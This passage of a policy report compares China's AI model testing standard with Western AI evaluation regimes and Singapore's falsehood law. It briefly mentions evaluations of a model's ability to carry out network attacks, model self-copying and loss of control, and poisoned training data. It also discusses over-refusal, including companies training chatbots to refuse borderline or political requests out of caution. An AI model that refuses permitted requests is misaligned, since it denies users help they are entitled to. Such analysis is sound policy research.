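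The phrase about the national image shows how these parts work together. It falls under the same risk as national security and the national interest, so the company needs 50 general questions, 200 keywords and 20 must-refuse questions for all three together, and may divide them as it likes. But China's image is also one of the subjects on which the model must answer 20 questions. A model loses marks if it goes silent whenever China's reputation comes up or if it answers with harsh criticism, but not if it answers favourably.

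### What the pass marks reward

If a company includes only the minimum number of questions on each of these risks, a general bank of 2,000 questions has 140 on the rights of other people. A sample of 1,000 with the same mix has 70. A model could fail all 70, exposing private data, defaming people and encouraging self-harm, and still score 93 percent if it made no mistakes on the rest.

Much the same is true of the three risk categories meant to protect the state. Each has 50 questions, which together works out to 75 in the sample, so a model that failed all of them could still score 92.5 percent. The general test is therefore about as lenient on subversion as on breaches of privacy.

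The difference comes from the refusal test, whose must-refuse bank needs to cover only core values and discrimination. The three state-protecting risks make up at least 60 of the bank's 500 questions, or 36 in a sample of 300, and a model that answered all 36 would exceed its allowance of 15 more than twice over. A model that gave out home addresses or coached people in starving themselves might not be penalized on this test, because the bank need not include such requests.

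Bit Wise concludes that the standard's primary goal is to manage politically sensitive content. The numbers in the standard support a weaker claim, that politics and discrimination come ahead of everything else. Both question banks must have slightly more questions on discrimination than on core values, and most of the core-values risks are not, on their face, about the state. Core values clearly come first only in the keyword library.

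Testing seems to be more political in practice than the written standard requires. Language Log's blog post *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal article in which people familiar with the matter said the regulator required companies to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline. Roughly half related to political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Under the final standard's minimums, questions about the three state-protecting risks need to make up only 12 percent of a 500-question bank. The article relies on unnamed sources, and it predates the final standard, so the share may have changed.

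The minimums also don't show what the questions cover. Companies do not publish their question banks, but the China Media Project found sample questions on sale as a supplement to the standard, partly written by a body that was central to drafting it. The samples treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and the democratisation of Taiwan as "undermining national unity". They list academic research and public artworks as possible terrorism or extremism. These are a vendor's samples, not the regulator's own test, but they suggest that even the item on terrorism, which looks closest to foreign lists, can cover a good deal of dissent.

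### Where weapons come in

The list of 31 risks does not explicitly mention biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A tester could classify a request for a nerve agent recipe under terrorism, danger to health or the catch-all for illegal content, but the standard does not require testers to include such a request.

Bit Wise reports that the drafters based the standard on a technical document from February 2024, which told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons. The document gave no details. The May 2024 draft of the standard left this passage out, as does the final version.

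China does cover most of these dangers elsewhere, in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC released in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the framework warns that terrorists might obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through an AI system that retrieves documents. The framework proposes, among other remedies, keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data. It also discusses humans losing control of advanced AI, and suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. The closest passage to cybercrime that the paper describes is a warning that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

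The framework, however, is guidance, and no company has to pass a test on it. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and that this is unlikely to change. They take the new attention to weapons seriously, and they expect China to turn guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. Ten days after the framework came out, the committee behind it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Under the two documents as they stand, a developer must show that its chatbot refuses subversive questions but is only advised to keep information about nerve agents out of its training data.

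### How companies prepare

An application includes the company's rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Bit Wise explains that companies run the standard's tests themselves or hire someone else to run them. The authorities then get access to the model before launch and run their own tests, which may be completely different from the company's.

Since nobody outside the government knows exactly what those tests contain, companies aim to exceed the written minimums. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, recommends 5,000 to 10,000 general questions instead of 2,000, because provincial offices of the regulator often expect more than the standard. It also recommends a refusal rate of 97 percent, which would allow nine wrong answers in a sample of 300 instead of 15. NetEase profits when compliance sounds demanding, but The Wall Street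 Journal's sources gave an even higher figure for the general bank, 20,000 to 70,000 questions. A company that fears an unseen test will probably also train its model to refuse borderline questions.

Woo reports in the Wall Street Journal article *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* that specialised agencies now help AI companies pass the test. This may be a recent change, since almost no company used an outside tester when Bit Wise was writing. However, helping a company prepare for the test is different from grading it.

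Bit Wise also points out that the draft's tests fell short of red teaming because they used simple questions and answers, without deliberate attempts to trick the model. The final standard asks companies to monitor for attacks on their models. It also comes closer to red teaming by defining a test question bank as one that can provoke risky output. Still, a model could pass just by recognising sensitive questions when they are asked plainly.

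Companies must keep complying after launch. The standard requires them to update the keyword library every week and the question banks every month, which lets them add terms and questions about a new scandal soon after it breaks. They must also employ people to monitor the service and keep up with national policy. If a user keeps entering forbidden content, the company must suspend that user's service. The standard doesn't specify how many attempts trigger a suspension, but the Wall Street Journal reported a limit of three improper questions in a row or five in a day. A student could reach that limit by rephrasing a question about 1989 a few times.

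Models that run on a phone must also comply. They must have a security module that checks output against a keyword library and keeps a log that the phone can upload or export. These requirements apply to foreign companies too. Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, lists Apple Intelligence among seven on-phone services whose filings the regulator announced in July 2026.

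The companies' public complaints have mostly been about training data. Alibaba argued in April 2024 that regulators should relax controls on training data, except those covering national security, personal information and trade secrets. It wanted them to restrict models' outputs instead, and did not ask them to drop the political rules.

### What is known of enforcement

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions that rely on an already filed model had registered with local offices. CEIAS gives totals of 611 and 306 for November 2025, so filings have doubled and local registrations have tripled in about a year. Apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use. The notice does not give the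 number of rejections, so these figures do not show how hard it is to pass the filing process.

Some individual penalties are public. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) describes a platform in Chongqing whose chat function generated prohibited material because its operator had not set up the required moderation. Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT on the mainland* reports that the authorities punished several website operators in the first half of 2024 for selling access to ChatGPT. Selling access to a foreign chatbot lets users bypass the whole testing system, whatever they plan to ask.

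The CAC has also run a national campaign since April 2026 against unregistered models, weak filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI content. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), an official statement on the first phase, reports action against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, and the removal of over six million items of illegal content. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), a machine-written summary, gives later figures of 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps.

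The numbers are huge, but they do not distinguish fraud from dissent. The campaign's second phase targets impersonation, harm to children and paid trolling, which most governments would like to stop. It also targets "false information", which may mean an invented earthquake or an accurate report that officials deny. The examples in Xinhua's statement are also mixed. Some are ordinary security work. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, blocks users who try to write viruses or phishing software, a danger missing from the list of 31 risks, and DeepSeek screens its training data for samples that could secretly manipulate a model. Other measures would work equally well against scammers and dissidents. Alibaba has improved its keyword blocking, and Zhipu, another developer, now checks for users who change their apparent purpose partway through a conversation.

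### How much can be said for the standard

Most of the 31 risks on the list are unremarkable, and only three are explicitly about protecting the state. Even the China Media Project, which is highly critical, accepts that some of the risks match international standards. A Chinese user whose chatbot leaks her medical history or refuses to discuss jobs for women has the same interest in safety as a user anywhere else. That is a good reason to include those risks, but it doesn't justify the item on the national image, because Article 19 does not allow governments to restrict speech for that purpose.

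The limit on needless refusals means that a company can't satisfy the standard with a model that declines every question about China. Many researchers would welcome a regulator penalising over-refusal, but the limit is weaker than it looks. CEIAS notes that nobody publishes the must-answer questions and that companies most likely write their own, so a model can pass on easy ones and still refuse harmless questions on nearby subjects. A model built for a special field may leave out subjects that don't concern it, but the standard then moves those subjects to the must-refuse bank, so a medical chatbot could have to decline questions on Chinese history. An answer to a must-answer question can also still be propaganda, which CEIAS found fairly often when it put political questions to Chinese models.

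There is also some doubt about how strictly China will apply these requirements. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials hesitate to regulate too much because they fear holding back the country's AI. CSET says it is unclear whether the government can enforce the stricter measures, since Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and respecting copyright were hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing has suggested that companies can hide what data they used.

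Those doubts are mostly about training data, where an inspector has to rely on a company's records. An inspector can test whether a chatbot will criticise the Party by questioning it for a few minutes. If enforcement is patchy, the rules on personal information and copyright will probably go unenforced before the political ones do.

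## What government AI testers elsewhere count as harm

The United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the European Union test AI models or tell companies to test them, but they disagree about what the tests should look for. None of them makes a chatbot pass a political test before the public can use it.

The tests range from dangerous capabilities to opinion. Tests of dangerous capabilities check whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, or can escape its operators' control. Tests for manipulation and discrimination fall in the middle of the range. Opinion tests look at whether a model's answers are neutral or repeat a particular government's claims. China's standard covers most of this range, but not weapons or hacking.

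Capability tests and content tests need different methods, because refusals get in the way of a capability test but are often what a content test measures. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the testers switched off some safeguards on American models so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. In a content test, somebody also has to decide which answers are right.

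| Test or rule | What counts as harm | Who sets the list | Voluntary? | Results published? | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, serious crime | The institute, within limits set by ministers | Yes | Some | No direct penalty |
| US federal testing centre | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Commerce Department, with growing White House involvement | Yes, for American companies | Some, lately on Chinese models | No direct penalty, though other officials can act |
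| EU code of practice | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Independent experts, with the Commission's approval | The code is; the law behind it is not | Mostly in summary | The Commission can demand changes or impose fines |
| Singapore's red-teaming exercise | Cultural bias | The media and technology regulator | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| US scoring of Chinese models | Agreement with Chinese Communist Party claims | White House policy, carried out by the testing centre | Chinese companies had no say | In 2025, reportedly not since | A public warning |
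| US federal purchasing rules | Untruthful or ideologically slanted answers | The President and the budget office | Required of companies that sell to agencies | Vendors report to the agency | Possible loss of the contract |

### Weapons and hacking

The UK institute focuses more than the others on dangerous capabilities. In February 2025, the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

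In one such assessment, British and American testers gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a simulated company network and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

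Very little of this depends on opinion. A tester's view of the Chinese government doesn't affect whether a model reaches step 17. But the testers chose the tasks and the computing budget, and their network had no active defenders, so people can reasonably disagree about what the result means for a real company.

Research on AI persuasion is harder to separate from politics. In 2025 researchers at the UK institute and several universities published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to chatbots about political issues. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers measured how well the chatbots persuaded people and did not rank opinions, which is probably how the work fits with the institute's promise to leave free speech alone. A minister could still cite the results to argue for limits on political chatbots.

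The American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The title of NIST's official description gives its third and current name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its unclassified tests of commercial models are supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its remit also includes "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' systems, which is much closer to the opinion end of the scale. The remit has no equivalent for American systems.

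American companies take part by agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the centre test models before release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no company or federal official has to act on the findings. The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but according to Transformer it has more influence within its own government.

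Politics can still affect what happens to a company after a test of hacking ability, even when the test itself doesn't involve political opinions. In 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and the tests appear to have had little effect on it. The White House had already removed the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of its hostility to the company.

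Outsiders now have less chance to check. Budd (2026), a Republican senator's letter to two White House officials, describes an executive order of June 2026 that set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. In his letter, Budd asked the two officials to let the centre publish where possible. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House declined to publish a testing framework it had gone over with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others.

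ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, goes too far in saying that the centre has stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes three assessments, all of Chinese models, published after the reported order to stop, and a draft guide open for comment until February 2027. The public can therefore still learn something about the dangers of Chinese models, but has much less official information about the American models that more Americans use.

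The centre has also moved closer to the President. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three senior officials would move to the White House, and the Associated Press found that staff had been asked to report informally to an office there. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers think the move could bring the centre more money and attention. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that officials could soften or alter the centre's findings to please the industry.

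### Manipulation and bias

The EU's list includes the same dangers and adds harmful manipulation. The list comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies with the most capable models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or show it some other way. Signatories must assess four risks in every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

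The code defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people do not know about or could not reasonably detect.

This definition is viewpoint-neutral, at least on paper, because it treats campaigns for and against a government the same way. "Distortion" is hard to identify, though, because a tester needs some idea of what voters would have believed otherwise. Every election campaign tries to persuade large populations, and most now use some personalised targeting. Whether the influence is hidden is a better test. A party that uses a model to write leaflets is persuading people openly, whereas a party that uses one to run thousands of fake accounts, which befriend voters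 before bringing up immigration, is hiding its influence.

The companies carry out these assessments themselves and report to the Commission's AI Office. The code doesn't require them to refuse political requests, but refusing them all would be an easy way to look safe, and it would deny help to ordinary campaigners. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's duties on these models. The Commission has little to gain from a model that refuses to draft a campaign leaflet, but the risk of a fine gives a cautious company a reason to refuse too much.

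Singapore has gone further in testing what models say. In late 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the media and promotes the technology industry, ran a public red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. Participants from nine Asian countries questioned four models, including Claude and Llama, in English and in their own languages, looking for stereotypes about traits such as gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality and class. The authority published the results in February 2025.

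The exercise relied on people from the countries concerned to judge what counts as a stereotype. That seems sensible, because a tester in California may not notice an insult to a minority in Vietnam, but it also makes the result depend on who is invited. A government that chose its testers from the majority community would probably record fewer insults to the minority and perhaps more to the majority. However, nothing in the exercise protected governments from criticism, and no company had to change its model because of it.

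### Scoring agreement with Beijing

The United States has the most openly political test of any Western government. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the centre to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", as quoted in Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

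The first results came that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, mostly on ability, cost and security. It also found that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American ones. This part of the test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the absolute rates: DeepSeek V3.1 matched the Party's claims in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models.

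Three months later, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* named the measure the "CCP alignment score", defined as the average percentage of Party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question from the set. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The centre had added questions since September, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The gap between languages is probably the most useful finding, because a buyer who tried the model only in English would miss most of the problem.

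The best reason to think this differs from what the Chinese regulator does is that a score restricts nobody. DeepSeek did not need the centre's approval, and Americans could still download its models after reading the report. Under Article 19 of the Covenant, a state has to justify its restrictions on speech, and publishing a measurement isn't one. People also have good reason to want to know whether a chatbot repeats a government's propaganda, and a published score helps them find out. Because the test targets claims that a state enforces through censorship, it could expose state speech control that users would otherwise not see.

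One reason for the opposite answer is that an American agency decides which of Beijing's claims are false or misleading, and a model scores better the less it agrees with them. A model could get a perfect score by contradicting everything the Chinese government says, including what is true. The published results include no matching score for agreement with Washington's claims, even though American models are the standard for comparison. Lutnick also did not present the results neutrally, saying they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

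The score may also miss a lot of censorship. It counts agreement, so a chatbot that refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would presumably score better than one that repeated the official account, even though neither would tell the user what happened.

It seems right to distinguish the two activities as long as no decision depends on the score. The Chinese regulator can keep a model off the market for its answers about Taiwan, whereas the American centre could only embarrass the model's maker. If a federal agency made a low score a condition of buying a model, the difference would shrink, because companies would have a reason to train their models towards the US government's account of China. A matching test on American official claims would make the measurement more credible, but the centre would be checking the claims of the government it works for.

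These scores no longer appear in published evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) covers ability and cost, and the July assessment of Kimi K3 covers only hacking. Khanna cites press reports that the centre no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship, and he asked the Commerce Department whether it would test for them again.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

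The rule for American models that comes closest to regulating opinion applies to federal purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should be accurate and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should not slant its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

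The order cites some real failures. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, and another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but would celebrate those of other races. People of any politics could object to both, because the first is inaccurate and the second treats the same request differently depending on race.

The definition of DEI is much broader than those examples. It includes suppressing facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose a housing official asks a model why banks reject some groups' mortgage applications more often. A good answer would probably mention income, credit history and discrimination, and might say that researchers disagree about how much each explains. It is unclear whether listing systemic racism as an explanation would count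 as accuracy or as dogma. The order is also not very neutral itself, because it requires neutrality but names only one side's ideas as the problem.

The order does allow developers to build in ideological judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them, and a company can comply by disclosing documents such as its system prompt. It is therefore partly a rule against hidden slant, which is easier to defend than a rule against opinions.

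The guidance for agencies is milder still. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the December memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Every vendor has to supply four things:

- the policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, its data or the system around it
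- guides for users
- a way for users to complain about answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules, and the vendor's own bias tests. The memorandum suggests testing with pairs of prompts on political subjects, which would catch a slant in either direction. For example, a tester might ask for one speech in favour of a tax cut and another against it, then compare them.

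There is no pass mark or government question bank. Staff report answers that they think break the principles, and the vendor gets a chance to fix the problem. If it refuses, the agency can end the contract and, under the order, charge the vendor for removing the model. The rules do not bind national security systems. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), for example, passes the two principles on to the department's purchasing staff.

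Supporters of the order can fairly say that the government, like any customer, may choose what it buys. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private marketplace, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to other customers. A public agency also has good reason to avoid a chatbot that lectures citizens on politics, whichever party the chatbot favors.

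Critics see a bigger effect because training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts may well change the model that everyone uses. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the order with Biden's, which warned that AI could make existing inequities worse, and quotes Trump's boast that he had made it "uncool to be woke". On this view, the government has replaced one official idea of bias with another. The guidance is less open to these criticisms than the order, but it is vague enough to give whoever runs the agency a lot of discretion. An official who wanted to punish a company for its chatbot's answers about the President could call them partisan, and the company might find it easier to change the answers than to argue.

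The administration is also having NIST revise its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. A notice now attached to the framework says that the Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. The revision is still in progress, and companies will remain free to measure all three. Removing misinformation could be good for free speech, because governments often use that category against their critics. But the same instruction removes two other subjects that the administration dislikes, so a principled concern for speech is a less convincing explanation.

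### What a narrow remit leaves out

Many people who worry about state censorship would like government testers to test only for risks from weapons, hacking and loss of control, and they have a strong case. A tester can check whether a model's malware works without knowing the user's politics, and a government would struggle to turn that test against its critics. The UK's promise to stay away from bias and free speech also keeps an institute with close links to the security services from judging what people may say.

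The objection is that leaving a harm off the list is also a political choice, and the history of the lists supports this. *AIR-Bench 2024* found that in 2024 discrimination was one of the few harms that Chinese, American and European rules all listed. The UK institute has since set bias aside, and the American centre's stated priorities do not include it. The EU experts' first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks, but the final version does not include it among the four that every signatory must assess.

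Testing a model's hacking skills does not help a person it turns down for a flat because of bias. Khanna makes a similar complaint, though his politics differ from those of most people who want bias tests dropped. He thinks the government will understand Chinese models less well if the centre stops reporting on Chinese propaganda. In both cases, somebody did decide that the subject, bias or Chinese propaganda, mattered less.

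Companies' own rules also still apply when a government withdraws. Some of the strictest limits on political use in 2024 came from companies. OpenAI, for instance, barred people from using its models to build tools for political campaigning or lobbying, though no American law required the ban. If the state tests only for weapons, a campaigner may meet as many refusals as before, but they will come from a company that voters can't remove.

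A capability-only remit is political in what it ignores, but omitting a harm from a test doesn't punish or silence anyone, and another body can still measure it. A discrimination regulator or a university can test for bias without asking the UK institute. It is much harder for an outsider to undo the effect of a state test that penalises an opinion, because the company has already trained its model to pass. A capability-only remit gives officials fewer ways to control what people say, which seems more important than what it omits when the tester answers to ministers.

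We can't infer much about a government's other powers from the narrow remit of its AI testers. Singapore's exercise tested for stereotypes, not for criticism of ministers, but a separate law lets ministers order people to correct online statements the ministers consider false.

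## Laws against false statements and how they have been enforced

Singapore's parliament passed that law, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), in May 2019. Other governments have since passed or attempted similar laws. The enforcement records of these laws are useful evidence about AI, because many harm taxonomies also include misinformation. To mark down a chatbot for false claims, a regulator must first decide which claims are false, and legislators have had the same problem when regulating what people say.

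### The parts of a falsehood law

A law against false statements first needs a rule for deciding what is false, and that rule can be hard to write. Suppose a woman posts after an earthquake that the rescue agency has no tents, when it has tents in a warehouse but none in her town. Whether her post is false depends on whether it refers to her town or to the agency's whole stock.

Some laws against false statements cover only disinformation, which the speaker knows to be false, while others cover honest mistakes as well. Most also require some harm, such as panic or a distorted election. Under some laws the speaker must intend the harm, while under others an official need only think it possible. The UN Human Rights Committee and the US Supreme Court both reject punishing statements only because they are false.

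It matters whether a judge or the minister responsible for the tents applies these rules to her post. The penalty may be a notice under the post or three years in prison. She also needs a way to appeal, which is much more useful before the penalty takes effect.

The Center for News, Technology & Innovation's *Most "Fake News" Legislation Risks Doing More Harm Than Good* (2024) examined 32 laws and bills on fake or false news from 31 countries, dating from 2020 to 2023. Only seven defined the term. Fourteen clearly named an authority to decide what is false, often a minister or a government commission. Twenty allowed prison sentences, from less than a month in Lesotho to 20 years in Zimbabwe.

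The centre argues that the other 18 texts leave the decision to the government by default. That is doubtful for criminal laws, because when the text names no one to decide, a court normally does. This may not help much if the government controls the court. The review also covers only what the texts allow, and some were never passed into law.

The six measures below differ on almost every part.

| Measure | What counts as false | What the speaker must know or intend | Required harm | Who decides first | Penalty | Appeal |
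|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: POFMA (2019) | A false or misleading statement of fact | Nothing, for a correction; knowledge or reason to believe it is false, for the main crime | A minister considers action to be in the public interest | A minister; a court for crimes | A correction notice; fines or prison for defiance | To the minister, then the High Court |
| Turkey: Article 217/A (2022) | False information about security, public order or health | Sole intent to cause anxiety, fear or panic | Likely to disturb public peace | A prosecutor, then a criminal court | One to three years in prison | Higher courts |
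| UK: false communications offence (2023 Act) | A message with false information | Knowledge that it is false, and intent to harm | Intended physical or psychological harm that is more than trivial | Police and prosecutors, then a court | A fine or a short prison term | Higher courts |
| France: election law (2018) | Plainly inaccurate or misleading claims of fact | Deliberate spread, on a mass scale, by artificial or automated means | Risk to the fairness of a coming vote | A judge, within 48 hours | An order to stop the spread | An appeal court, within 48 hours |
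| India: fact-check unit (2023 rules) | Whatever the unit called fake, false or misleading about central government business | Judges disagreed | None | The government's own unit | Platforms risked losing legal immunity for the post | None within the rules |
| Australia: misinformation bill (2024) | Content reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive | Nothing, for misinformation | Likely serious harm of a listed kind | Platforms, supervised by the media regulator | Fines on platforms | Never tested |

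### How a minister in Singapore orders a correction

According to a parliamentary answer from Singapore's digital ministry, a minister may issue a correction direction if somebody has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister thinks a correction is in the public interest (MDDI, 2024). Each minister decides on statements in their own field, so the health minister deals with claims about hospitals. The Act defines the public interest to include preventing a loss of public confidence in the government. Article 19 of the Covenant has no such ground for restricting speech, but Singapore has not joined the Covenant.

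In Singapore, the recipient of a correction direction must attach a notice saying that the statement is false, usually with a link to the government's account, but can leave the original post up. If the recipient doesn't comply, typically within a day, the minister can order the platform to show the notice to everyone in Singapore who saw the post. Stronger orders can require a statement to be removed or a site to be blocked. A page with three directions against it for different falsehoods within six months can be made a "declared online location", which must carry a warning to readers and may not make money.

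A recipient who disagrees asks the minister to cancel the direction and, if that fails, goes to the High Court. The Singapore Judiciary's *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* explains the test that the Court of Appeal laid down in 2021. The judge works through five questions:

1. What did the minister take the statement to mean?
2. Does the post make that statement, as an appreciable part of its audience would read it?
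3. Is it a statement of fact?
4. Is it false?
5. Has at least one person in Singapore accessed it?

The recipient must first give the court some reason to suspect that the direction fails on one of these points, and the minister must then respond. The author's intended meaning is irrelevant. In this kind of appeal, a judge can review whether the post was false, but the court leaves it to the minister to decide whether correcting it is in the public interest.

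The second question was important in a case involving the opposition Singapore Democratic Party, which had written of a "rising proportion" of local professionals losing their jobs. The minister treated this as a claim that the number of job losses was rising, which was false. The court accepted that enough readers would take it that way and upheld the directions. A direction can therefore stand if one reasonable reading of a post is false, even if its author meant something else.

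The party did win on a graph about "local" employment. The court set aside the half of one direction that dealt with the graph, because the minister had counted permanent residents as local while the post was about "home-grown" Singaporeans. Courts can therefore overturn directions under the Act, though their review is narrow. In the same judgment, the news site The Online Citizen lost its appeal over a Malaysian group's claims of brutal hangings in a Singapore prison. The court did not accept as a defence that the site had only reported the claims.

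The court held that a correction direction does not restrict free speech, because the recipient can keep the post up and tell readers that the matter is in dispute. This is also the government's best argument for the law. It is less convincing to a recipient who thinks the post is true, since they commit a crime if they refuse to carry the correction notice.

### Who receives the orders

The official totals support the claim that Singapore rarely removes posts. POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) lists 92 cases, 146 correction directions and 39 directions to platforms to attach notices. Ministers had issued no stop-communication directions, which can force an author to take a statement down. But the totals also include eight orders that blocked or disabled access to whole websites or pages. The government later cancelled one and lifted another.

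The law's first big test was the general election of July 2020. *Five years of Pofma* (Goh, 2024), a Straits Times review of every order up to June 2024, found 20 correction directions between the start of the formal campaign and polling day. Those 20, issued in under three weeks, were more than a sixth of the 113 correction directions in roughly the law's first four and a half years. Senior civil servants issued directions in place of ministers during the campaign. One went to the news site New Naratif over an interview with an opposition candidate, Paul Tambyah, according to CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civil liberties.

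Teo (2021), in *Civil Society Responses to Singapore's Online "Fake News" Law*, found that most uses of the law in the election period concerned speech critical of the government, and that no use was recorded for the next nine months. That is a long gap for a government that considers online falsehoods a constant threat, even though an election produces more claims worth checking and this one took place during a pandemic.

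Asia Sentinel's *Singapore's 'Fake News' Law* has the best available figure for the opposition's share, reporting that 35 of the first 100 uses were against opposition parties and political figures. The figure comes from a database belonging to Terry Xu, editor of The Online Citizen and one of the law's most frequent targets. Its political figures include Alex Tan, a dissident blogger in Australia, and leaving him out could lower the share considerably. Goh's count is independent of Xu's and shows a similar concentration. Of 163 orders, Tan and his pages received 27, The Online Citizen and its successor site 21, and the opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam 12, for a total of 37 percent.

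The government has defended this pattern from the start. Three of the first four directions went to opposition politicians or parties, and the fourth went to Tan. S. Iswaran, the minister then responsible, called this a "convergence", or perhaps a coincidence (South China Morning Post, *Singapore defends fake news law, saying it’s a ‘coincidence’ that politicians targeted*). He said it resulted from what those people had published, and that ministers always give their reasons so that citizens can compare both versions. In 2026 the digital ministry gave a similar explanation for the 25 correction directions that The Online Citizen and its affiliated pages had received in six years, saying that the site kept publishing falsehoods (MDDI, 2026).

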